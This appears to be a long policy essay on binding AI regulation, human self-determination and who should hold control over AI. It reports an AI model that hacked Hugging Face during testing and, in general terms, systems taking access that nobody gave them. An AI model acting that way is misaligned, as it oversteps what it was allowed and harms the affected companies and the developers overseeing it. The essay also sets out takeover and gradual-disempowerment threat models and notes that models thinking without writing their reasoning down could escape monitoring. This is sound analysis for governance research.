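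The 80% figure depends on the values chosen for µ, *e* and *n*, which nobody has measured for real companies. The model also assumes a single race with a single prize, whereas real developers release many AI models and can learn from each one. It is good evidence that a binding rule can benefit the companies it restrains, but it is little help in estimating how dangerous the present race is.

### Outsiders cannot check safety claims

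A regulator can enforce a shared rule only if it can tell who is breaking it. AI companies hold most of the evidence, in test results, activity logs and unreleased models. They have reasons to withhold bad news from investors, customers and rivals, and they can withdraw access they gave voluntarily. Supporters of binding law conclude that outsiders need a legal right to inspect this evidence.

More than a dozen groups made this argument to Senate leaders in September 2026, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They welcomed the companies' recent transparency commitments but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". According to SCL, the British parliamentary committee that wants a new regulator heard similar evidence from former employees, who said that commercial pressure, contracts and the fear of losing money can discourage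 staff from raising concerns.

Sometimes the developer does not know what happened either. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, ten members of Congress complained that OpenAI took about a week to realise that its model had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They concluded that the public could not rely on companies to choose which incidents to report. But a stricter reporting duty would not have helped during that week, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The incident is therefore a better argument for letting outsiders examine logs and systems directly than for stricter reporting duties.

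A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such a broad right increases the risk of theft, since every extra copy of the weights is another target. Letting inspectors work on the developer's own computers would reduce that risk.

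Voluntary access offers no protection against a company that stops cooperating, and that company may have the most to hide. However, several leading developers already let government institutes test their models, and companies may be more candid with a partner than with an inspector. This is a reason to keep cooperative testing alongside a legal right to test models.

In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, teams take more risks when they know how capable everyone is. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, full knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Publishing every developer's progress could therefore speed up the race. A law can avoid much of this by having developers report detailed capability results to a regulator in confidence and publish only what people need to judge their safety.

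### Some failures cannot be corrected

Waiting for proof of harm works only if people survive the harm and can still fix its cause. Extinction rules out both, but even an ordinary decision to publish a model's weights can make the cause impossible to fix, because anyone with a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June because it controlled access to the model. If it had published the weights, it could not have recalled the copies from other people's computers.

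A regulator can delay a release and allow it a month later, but it cannot reverse a decision to allow the publication of weights. That difference can determine whether testing is worthwhile. Suppose a model would bring the public $10 billion in benefits if it were safe, but there is a 1% chance that it has a hidden ability that would cause $500 billion in damage. A reliable test would reveal the ability, but the delay would cost $1 billion.

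| | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights: $500 billion damage if dangerous | +$4.9 billion | +$8.9 billion |
| Access the developer can cut off: $10 billion damage if dangerous | +$9.8 billion | +$8.9 billion |

The second row assumes that the developer notices the first signs of harm and withdraws the model before the damage exceeds $10 billion. Releasing the model immediately is then better than testing it first, but testing first is better when nobody can withdraw the model, even though the chance of danger is the same.

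Delay is irreversible too, since some patients will die before a new treatment arrives, and this limits how long the argument can justify waiting. For the published weights in the example, testing stops being worthwhile once the delay costs more than $5 billion. The argument also doesn't justify waiting when the delay would reveal nothing new.

Another objection is that minor failures will come first and teach governments what to do. The ten members of Congress called the summer's incidents "warning shots" and said there might not be another. Small failures are useful if someone detects and acts on them, but there may be none if a system hides its intentions or if humans lose control gradually.

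Laws can also be hard to undo, but legislators can set them to expire, whereas model weights can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded them. The draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have lifted its ban on certain state AI laws after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Congress could put a similar expiry date on a safety rule.

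### Principles first, detailed rules later

Legislators who accept these arguments still have to decide how much detail to put in the statute. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles. Besides their view of what regulators can do well, their recommendation depends on five assumptions: the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, many safety practices are immature, developers are best placed to improve those practices, developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and developers can cope with legal uncertainty. If these assumptions are wrong, Schuett and colleagues think more detailed rules may be better.

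Two of the assumptions are in tension, because the people who know most about safety practices also have reasons to choose lenient ones. Close oversight could limit this problem, but it requires skilled regulators, so Schuett and colleagues want governments to build expertise urgently.

A law might begin, for example, by requiring developers to keep dangerous models contained during tests. Inspectors would compare how each developer did this and order improvements where the methods were weak. Once they found a method that worked, the regulator could require every developer to use it. Other duties, such as a deadline for reporting incidents, can be exact from the start.

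American states have followed only part of this advice. The Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) found that three leading state bills had converged on transparency, partly in response to the fight over California's SB 1047, which would have created new liability for developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that national politics had also moved away from strict rules since 2023, when OpenAI openly supported licensing. The resulting state laws provide some of the visibility that Anderljung and colleagues wanted, but few binding standards and little of the oversight that Schuett and colleagues consider necessary.

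Work from 2025 and 2026 revises the approaches in both papers. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models, which changes whom the standards would cover. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants the government to set mandatory standards itself, which would leave developers less discretion than Schuett and colleagues would allow at first. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from nothing.

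The coalition is right that developers should not decide how much risk is acceptable. But choosing the technical methods that keep risk below the limit is a separate decision. A statute can reserve the first decision for the government and still leave developers some freedom over methods while knowledge is poor.

### Are statutes too slow?

A common objection to binding law is that AI changes faster than legislatures can act, and the record in Congress partly supports this. The FRONTIER Act went from public draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* described as fast for legislation on any subject. But by mid-September the bill was still waiting for a hearing, and Jay Obernolte, its Republican author, called the legislative process "frustratingly slow". At the end of that month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold,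 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, compared the Senate to a glacier facing a torrent of AI risks, as quoted in Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*.

A law takes time to pass and more time to take effect. Most duties in the draft SAFE AI Act, whose outline the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs released in November, would start 18 months after enactment. (Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same name.) If Congress passed the bill on the day it reconvened in January 2027, those duties would begin in July 2028. If recursive self-improvement produced a dangerous system before then, only the draft's emergency powers would be available to stop it.

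Some of the wait is useful, because officials need time to write standards and hire people who can test models. But some duties need less preparation than others. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to start testing. Congress could also bring in access rights and incident reporting early, before the more technical duties.

Congress can also set a goal in statute, such as preventing models from escaping during tests, and let an agency write the technical standard and update it without a new vote. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives up part of this advantage. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but the change would take effect only if Congress approved it. This protects developers from an agency that keeps widening its own reach, but the definition is the part of the law most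 likely to go out of date, and Congress is slower to act than an agency.

Delegation shortens the delay but does not remove it, because agencies have to follow lengthy procedures too. They may also lack the staff to keep their standards up to date.

A broad legal duty to take reasonable precautions (a duty of care) goes out of date more slowly, because the precautions considered reasonable change as safety methods improve. A developer in 2029 would have to meet that year's expectations. Senate negotiators wanted to combine such a duty with a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The blocking power would matter more for preventing extinction, because a court ruling on reasonable care after the event would come too late.

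Legislative delay is therefore a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a poor reason to postpone the statute itself. A government that waits for a serious accident will still have to draft a law, pass it and hire people to enforce it, and developers will keep training more capable models in the meantime.

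## Does self-determination require human control of AI?

The arguments for binding law so far depend on AI doing harm, but another would apply even if AI systems treated everyone well. On this view, people are entitled to run their own affairs, and they could not do so if AI systems they were unable to correct made the important decisions. If this is right, life under such systems could be an existential catastrophe even if people were comfortable and no one died, and governments have a reason to keep AI under human control that does not depend on predicting a disaster.

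### Three kinds of self-determination

Self-determination is the ability and right of a person or a people to decide matters that shape their own lives. For one person it means autonomy, such as choosing a job, a partner or a religion. For a people it means self-government, a right recognised in the first article of both of the main United Nations human rights covenants of 1966. For humanity it means being able to choose its future, including whether to build machines more capable than people. No institution makes that choice on humanity's behalf, and history so far has mostly been the unplanned result of many separate decisions.

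One of these can exist without the others. People might choose their own jobs and friends while AI systems decided every question of war, law and economic policy. A self-governing country might also use AI to watch its citizens so closely that few had much autonomy left.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), by the philosopher Adam Bales, describes three losses. "Incapacitation" is people's loss of the ability to build a good life, for example because they cannot get food or form relationships. "Disenfranchisement" is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. "Domination" is illegitimate power over someone else. Not all power over others is illegitimate. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their benefit.

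### Directing a system, vetoing its acts and taking power back

Suppose an AI system runs a country's electricity grid. Its operators direct it if they tell it which power stations to use. They have a veto if it makes its own plans but they can block any of them. They can take back control if they can dismiss the system and run the grid some other way.

A veto gives operators little control if the system makes thousands of adjustments a minute, because they cannot review that many and will approve nearly everything. To take back control, the country needs not only an off switch but also engineers who still know how to run a grid, officials with the legal authority to intervene, and enough information to tell when they should. If switching the system off would leave hospitals without electricity for a month, the operators would probably tolerate almost anything it did.

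A society that insisted on directing every AI system would lose most of the benefit of AI. The case for human control is most plausible if control means only that people can take power back from AI systems and veto irreversible acts, such as launching a nuclear weapon.

### The argument step by step

1. People are entitled to decide the matters that shape their common life.
2. AI systems that nobody could correct would decide those matters instead.
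3. Good treatment by those systems would not restore what people had lost.
4. People must therefore keep control of AI systems.

The opening claim is about who should decide, and it does not assume that people decide well. Most people accept a similar claim about colonies. A colony with competent rulers still has a claim to independence, even if its own politicians would make more mistakes. The entitlement has limits. A majority has no right to choose its neighbours' religion, for example, but such limits do not entitle an AI to decide instead.

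The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the entitlement is important enough to outweigh what people would gain by giving up control. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that people would lose something by giving up control.

### Would AI systems seize these decisions?

The claim that AI systems would decide the important matters is partly a prediction. Bales examines one way it could come true, in which AI systems seize power. Money, computers and influence are useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursues a goal has a reason to acquire them. This might seem to imply that people would lose power as AI systems gained it.

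Bales thinks this confuses the power to do things with power over others. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and her patients gain years of healthy life, so nobody has to lose. Domination always has a victim, but an AI system could become far more capable without dominating anyone. Anyone who claims that people would lose out has to explain why the system would control them or take what they need.

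An AI system might control people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off. But Bales finds that these motives apply only to systems in a middle range of ability. A weak system could not control people, and an extremely strong one would have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. Even within that range, trading with people might be safer for the system than forcing them, because people who are forced may retaliate, possibly with the help of other AI systems.

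The system's goals matter too. A system with the goal of making as much money as possible, for ever, might have a reason to run civilisation, but one that only has to advise on a single stock trade in the next minute has none. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting it is still speculative. The break-ins during testing in the summer of 2026 make limited goals slightly less reassuring, because they suggest that a system with a narrow task can still take access that nobody gave it, although entering another company's computers is a far smaller thing than running a country.

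### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose these decisions without any AI system trying to take them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of how this might happen. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
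3. As AI systems replace that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where an institution already rewards things that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area causes losses in others. Wealth buys political influence, for example, and political influence protects wealth.
6. People could end up permanently unable to affect what happens, or even to secure what they need to survive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

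One argument is that societies look after people partly because they need them. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and one that depends on soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil already have less reason to please their citizens. A state whose taxes came from AI companies and whose police were machines would have even less.

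In culture, ideologies that impoverished or killed their followers have usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep producing and spreading such ideologies without human followers. In the economy, consumers would have less influence over what companies make once they no longer earned wages. Both changes could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting or taxing the use of AI where it displaces them, and giving citizens better ways to take part in decisions. They also call for research on keeping institutions, as well as individual AI systems, in line with human interests. Most of these tasks fall to legislation because no single company can do them.

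### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. It accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that they would still own the companies and machines. Their income would come from capital, which AI systems could invest for them, and governments could tax anything the AI systems earned. People with money would also still decide which films and ideas sold. The post adds that the few dozen leaders of the strongest countries and AI companies could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen, then agree to prevent it.

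The post therefore predicts that a few people will end up with enormous power, unless AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. It roughly estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good objection to the final step of the argument, but it relies on property rights and taxes, which a state has to enforce. If citizens lose their influence over the state, their shares may not protect them. Ownership can also become nominal, as it did for English monarchs, who once controlled the customs revenue that officials collected in their name but now have almost no say in how the government spends it.

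Competition could also reduce the influence of careful owners. Suppose they hold 90% of all wealth, which grows by only 10% a year because they supervise their AI systems closely. The owners of the other 10% let their systems act freely, and their wealth grows by 20% a year. After about 25 years the two groups are equally rich, and after that most of the world's wealth is under little human supervision. The figures are invented, and a law requiring every owner to supervise closely would remove the difference in growth. But the post describes a similar scenario, in which sensible investors become a shrinking minority, and its author found it more convincing than expected.

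Most people would lose self-government whether AI systems or a few dozen other people took over the decisions they used to share in, so the difference would matter little to them. It matters more for existential risk, because a small ruling group would want humanity to survive and might one day lose power.

The post also suggests waiting, since gradual problems would become clearer as they developed, and people could use AI to help solve them. But *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a more sympathetic response, says gradual disempowerment could take only a few years. It calls this the "Phase 2" problem, which remains after developers have learned to align AI systems and prevented the worst misuse.

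### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would accept all this quietly. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. Their account has little room for strikes, political movements or conflict, so in it society slides towards disaster without serious opposition.

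Jedlička also thinks people's expectations can change the outcome. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or their votes might block it long before it could. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

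This shows that gradual disempowerment is not inevitable. But many movements won because their members could stop working, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that source of pressure. People would therefore have to resist while employers and governments still needed them. Jedlička does not expect this resistance to be peaceful. He thinks conflict started in anticipation of advanced AI could be as disruptive as the AI itself.

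### The kindly master

Many people would accept rule by AI systems if it made them healthy, safe and rich. The best-known argument that good treatment is not enough comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, whose account of domination Bales draws on. Pettit considers an enslaved man whose kind master never beats him, gives him no unwelcome orders and lets him live as he likes. If freedom means that nobody interferes, the man is free.

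Pettit says a man whose comfortable life depends entirely on his master's goodwill is not free, because the master could interfere whenever he wanted and would answer to nobody. The man has to watch the master's moods and be careful what he says. Domination depends on whether the people under a power can hold it to account, so a tax office that interferes with everyone does not dominate citizens who can challenge its decisions in court and vote to change the law.

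An AI system that nobody could correct would be in the master's position even if it meant well. Bales thinks that AI systems that controlled crucial military and economic systems would plausibly dominate people in this sense, even if they never used that control. He also cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that we should want to avoid being at the mercy of AI even if it never mistreats us.

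Sam Altman made the point more simply in November, when he said "I don't want to be a Labrador," according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A Labrador's owner decides where it lives, whether it has puppies and when a vet puts it down, even if the dog is well fed and loved.

The analogy is imperfect because a master can change his mind, whereas engineers might one day build an AI system that could never turn against people. Nobody would need to flatter such a system, and much of what makes the enslaved man's life bad would be gone. But the system would still decide what was good for people, and opinions about that change. If such a system had permanently enforced the moral views of most European governments in 1700, slavery would still be legal and women still could not vote.

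An AI system that changed its aims whenever people reconsidered theirs would avoid this, but only because people could correct it, which is a form of control. The hard case is a system that acts on its prediction of what people would want if they thought carefully. It might usually predict correctly, but nobody could overrule its mistakes.

Another objection is that Pettit's account makes domination far too common. A large enough group of neighbours could overpower anyone, yet most people are not dominated by their neighbours. The usual answer is that the neighbours would first have to organise and would then face police and courts. Bales suggests that some AI systems might similarly build institutions to restrain others. That would make abuse less likely, but people would still depend on institutions they could not change, like an enslaved person whose only protection was an agreement among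 slaveholders.

Pettit's idea of domination applies less well to gradual disempowerment, because there may be no master. If people lose control of decisions through thousands of separate purchases and contracts, nobody gains the power they lose. The objection to that outcome has to rest on people's entitlement to decide rather than on domination.

### Four cases of giving up control

Since 1997 British governments have let the Bank of England set interest rates independently. But the government sets the inflation target, the Treasury can give the Bank orders in an extreme emergency, and Parliament can repeal the law. Britain still governs itself, because it can take the power back. An AI system could set interest rates on the same terms. The risk is that after thirty years no human economists would know how to replace it, so Parliament could not in practice use its legal power to dismiss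 it.

A gambler who asks casinos to turn her away for a year exercises her autonomy by giving up some control over her future choices. This counts against any claim that self-determination requires keeping every option open. She needs the casinos to enforce the ban, because she could release herself at any time from a promise made only to herself. But the ban covers only gambling and ends after a year. A contract to obey someone for life has neither limit, and courts in free countries won't enforce one.

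Voters can justify delegating power to an AI for as long as they and their successors continue to support it, but they have no authority to take that choice away from their grandchildren. Suppose 90% of a country's voters choose, after a long and honest debate, to hand power permanently to a wise AI. Their decision is an act of self-government, and it would be odd to overrule it in the name of self-government. But the other 10% did not agree, and neither did children or anyone born later. Constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, but even Germany's, which forbids some amendments, allows the German people to freely adopt a new one. A permanent transfer of power to an AI would allow no such replacement.

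The voters might reply that a wise AI would be most useful when the public was about to do something foolish, and that a panicking public might dismiss it at that very moment. Being able to take power back does carry this risk, but a notice period or a second vote would reduce it without making the transfer permanent.

If an AI obeys one ruler, who can direct it, veto its acts and switch it off, then a human is fully in control of it. Everyone else is in the position of the enslaved man, and the ruler no longer needs soldiers or officials who might refuse an order. Human control is therefore not enough for self-determination, which also depends on which people and institutions have that control and whether everyone else can hold them to account.

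### What if control matters only for its results?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* raises the most direct objection, that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI system might govern far better. Refusing to hand over control could then be a serious mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make a family's big decisions. On this view, control is only a way to get good decisions, and people should give it up when something else works better.

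Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to keep the ability to take power back from AI, because nobody can yet be sure that an AI system is well aligned. Suppose that life under human government is worth 100, and that a permanent transfer of power to AI is worth 120 if the system is good and 0 if it is bad. A reversible transfer is worth a little less if the system is good, say 115, because supervision costs money and people sometimes interfere unwisely. If the system is bad, suppose people have a 50% chance of noticing in time and returning to 100, and otherwise end up at 0. The expected value of a reversible transfer to a bad system is then 50.

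| Chance that the system is good | Human government | Reversible transfer | Permanent transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 95.5 | 84 |
| 85% | 100 | 105.3 | 102 |
| 95% | 100 | 111.8 | 114 |

With these invented values, people should keep governing themselves if the chance is below about 77%, and should make the transfer permanent only if it is above about 91%. If a bad system would cause extinction, the loss is far greater than 100, and the chance would have to be even higher for a permanent transfer to be best.

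Once confidence is very high, someone who cares only about results would give up control for good, while someone who believes in the entitlement still would not. It is hard to treat the entitlement as absolute, because many people would accept a large loss of self-government if rule by AI were certain to save a hundred million lives. But no one can offer that certainty, and a reversible transfer of control could probably save most of the same lives.

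### Delegation, markets and the claims of AI

People delegate decisions to doctors, pilots and elected politicians. Choosing to delegate is an exercise of control if they understand what they are giving up and can take it back. Gradual disempowerment would often not meet these conditions, because each company or ministry chooses only how to do its own work and nobody chooses the combined result.

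People already lack full control of markets and bureaucracies. No one directs the world economy, and governments have repeatedly failed to prevent financial crises that almost nobody wanted. So it would be unfair to demand that people control AI systems more completely than they control anything else. But markets and bureaucracies consist of people, who can resign, strike, leak documents or refuse an order, and legislatures sometimes rewrite the rules. AI systems could remove these checks, and people's poor control of existing institutions is a reason to be careful about making them even harder to control.

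The final objection is that AI systems might have moral claims of their own. If a future system had experiences and interests, keeping it permanently under human command would make people its masters, and Pettit's argument against having even a kind master would apply to it. Nobody knows whether any AI system will have such interests. If one did, people might owe it protection from cruelty and some say over its own existence. It would not have a right to rule over people, since no person has that right either. But its moral claims would be a strong reason to hesitate before building a system that people could not safely free or decently control.

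### The Altman and Brockman statement

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have made human control the basis of a proposal to limit AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says AI should "maximize human empowerment". Altman and Brockman treat this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has also called for people to keep control.

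They propose two principles for standards that all developers would share, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limit could rise as safety methods improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The statement adds that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future.

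Their reason for the limits depends on the self-determination argument. They think even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. Such a system would do what people wanted, so someone who cared only about results would have little reason to object. Losing control of it is bad only if people need more than to be treated well. Altman and Brockman go further than the argument requires, because preferring never to build superintelligence puts control above every benefit it could bring.

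This position is stricter than the one Altman took in August, when he criticised people who would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. By early November he was writing that the need to keep control "should ultimately constrain AI progress", as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported. In a September post, described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), he also named two ways for AI to go very badly: people could lose control to AI, or power could become concentrated in one person or company.

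OpenAI's preferred basis for the thresholds is perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three words, its perplexity is 4, meaning its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own progress.

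A developer can easily measure perplexity, but like training compute, it could miss advances such as those behind OpenAI's o1, which need not make a model better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity also doesn't compare a model with people, so someone would have to decide which score marks a system too clever for people to control.

The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor a model. Researchers now do this partly by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. According to Business Today, Brockman said this may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. If so, people would begin to lose their veto, because models could form plans that people don't see and so can't block.

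In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment that shares the statement's title, the Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right that a limit doesn't restrain companies that can raise it whenever they feel confident. Altman himself called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. But a rule that stopped development until someone outside the company had confirmed that people could still monitor the model would be a real limit, stricter than anything American law now requires.

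## Who should hold that control: companies, governments or the public?

The limits that Altman and Brockman propose would keep people in control of AI, but don't specify which people. A company's directors, a president or an electorate could each hold that control. Choosing between light-touch and statutory regulation doesn't settle this. Under light-touch regulation, company leaders hold that control unless officials pressure them into sharing it. A statute could give it to a regulator that answers to courts and a legislature, or to one official with no oversight.

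We can compare these possibilities using Philip Pettit's idea of domination as unaccountable power. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies it to the companies behind social media and online advertising, whose algorithms can influence what people think and do. Users have little power over these companies, so Hamilton thinks the companies dominate them even when nobody means to interfere. Hamilton proposes giving people ways to hold the companies to account. By that standard, moving control of AI from a company to a government helps only if citizens can hold the government to account.

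### The democratic argument

According to the democratic argument, a decision to risk everyone's lives belongs to the people who would bear the risk, even if a company's directors would make it wisely. Suppose the directors conclude that a new model has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone and that its benefits justify the risk. They have accepted an expected eight million deaths on behalf of people who cannot remove them from office, many of whom have never used the product. Only public law gives those people a say, because voters can replace the legislators who decide how much risk to allow.

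Customers and employees have some influence over AI companies even without a law. A customer who stops buying a model is in no less danger if everyone else keeps using it, but employees can do more. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. The career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours thinks his resignation and the attack on Hugging Face did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. Even then, the resignation mattered mainly because it influenced legislators.

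A more serious objection is that most of the people at risk have no vote on a national law. Americans are about 4% of the people an American AI system could kill. Hamilton sees a similar problem with multinational technology companies, which any one government struggles to hold accountable. The democratic argument therefore supports international rules at least as strongly as American ones. But a statute passed by legislators who are accountable to more than 300 million people is still a large improvement on leaving the decisions to a few dozen executives.

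State laws have the same weakness on a smaller scale, since Californians have no right to decide for Texans. But Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

Dean Ball, the writer and former White House adviser, has a different view of what democracy requires. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", meaning that it responds to the public's impulses. On this view, legislators who restrict AI because of expert forecasts may be acting before their voters want them to. That is a fair warning against rules the public doesn't want, but voters can react to forecasts as well as disasters, as they do when they support flood defences in a town that has never flooded.

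### What if the state is the danger?

A government that can approve or seize frontier AI could use that power against its own citizens. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), Ball calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity" and opposes almost all AI regulation, including pauses and bans. He allows one exception, which readers who replied to the essay took to be catastrophic risk. One of them warned that government review of models before any catastrophe would invite "national-security capture".

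Ball also argues against licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He doubts that any single body could assess every risk from such a general technology, and expects both the industry and its opponents to put pressure on that body. He concludes that licensing is "too deep a concentration of power", and would have private organisations do much of the checking of safety claims. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now works for a company that a licensing law would restrain.

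He also expects markets to keep power dispersed. In a reply to readers of Hyperdimensional, he gives the example of a chip factory that uses AI agents and demands firm guarantees that competing factories will never see its data. If most businesses make similar demands, no single AI system will have access to everything. This is plausible for trade secrets, but a government can compel companies to hand over data whatever they have promised their customers.

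The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense shows that companies and governments can each fear the other's control. Anthropic refused a contract unless the department promised not to use its models for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance, according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, complained that the military had become "dependent on this one provider" and that the company wanted to impose its own policy preferences during an operation. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

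*The most important question nobody's asking about AI* accepts half of the government's case. For example, it says that if Elon Musk offered to sell Starlink access to the military but reserved the right to cut it off during any war Congress had not authorised, a defence secretary could reasonably refuse and buy elsewhere. Threatening to ruin a company for refusing the government's terms is different, because it leaves every supplier at the government's mercy.

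The same essay predicts that within 20 years AI will make up 99% of the workforce, including soldiers and police. That figure is a guess, but some military work already needs far fewer people. Project Maven, a US military AI programme, cut missile-targeting teams from 2,000 people to 20, according to The Cognitive Revolution's notes on its interview with Ball. If each team member had an independent 1% chance of refusing or exposing an unlawful order, someone in a team of 2,000 almost certainly would, but the chance falls to about 18% in a team of 20. A ruler could lower that chance further by choosing the 20 most loyal people.

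Reason proposes training AI models to behave ethically, so that they would refuse to help a government abuse its citizens. It compares this to the encryption tools that privacy activists built because they did not trust governments to restrain themselves. Human soldiers now protect citizens in part because they can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a model that refused such an order could replace some of that protection. But the company that trained the model would choose its ethics, and a model that overruled everyone would itself be beyond human control. The proposal is safer if the model can refuse to carry out an order but cannot resist correction or shutdown.

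### Governments can take power without a statute

The US government already intervenes in frontier AI without a law written for it, which weakens the argument against legislation based on fear of the state. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes the Department of Commerce deciding who could use the most powerful model while it fought the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats state control as a continuum. A government can impose conditions on access or release long before it takes ownership of a company.

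*Locked Down* predicts that governments will bring frontier AI under national-security control regardless of anyone's preferences. It warns that blindly trusting this process could leave the technology with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees" who then entrench themselves. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that export controls and restricted releases can strengthen companies and agencies together, because both keep access to models that everyone else has lost.

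A statute can limit officials as well as companies. It can state what evidence they need, make them publish their orders and bar them from using other powers instead. It can also separate the power to stop a model from the power to take it. An official who can only stop models might abuse that power to protect a friendly company from its rivals, but one who can take a model gains its capabilities, including surveillance and cyberattacks. Much of the danger that worries Ball comes from taking models, which a law on unsafe AI does not need to authorise.

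Congress could place similar limits on a project run by the government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of new models or an expansion of what existing ones may do. Technical staff as well as leaders could pause the work. These checks would help against a reckless project director, but they might do less against a president who wanted to misuse a finished model, because the board's members would be experts in technical risk rather than constitutional law. Ball opposes such a project for other reasons, including that it might be unable to employ foreigners, who make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies.

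### Could a few people seize power with AI?

Cotra (2026) explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* how a company might become stronger than a state. People will increasingly need AI to protect them from other AI. Software developers already use it to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and militaries could eventually depend on it completely. Today the leading companies are within a few months of each other. But if AI sped up its own development until each month brought as much progress as a year does now, a three-month lead would be equivalent to a three-year lead today.

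nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who gives those conditions a 50% chance of being met would put the overall risk from this source at about 12%.

Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, because the company's own government could notice its growing power and stop it.

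The estimates come partly from intuition and partly from a simple model whose inputs are also intuitive guesses, so the ranking of the routes deserves more attention than the percentages. Even the ranking depends on whether a government could still stop a company once the government's army depended on that company's AI. Michael's complaint about depending on one provider suggests that this problem has already begun.

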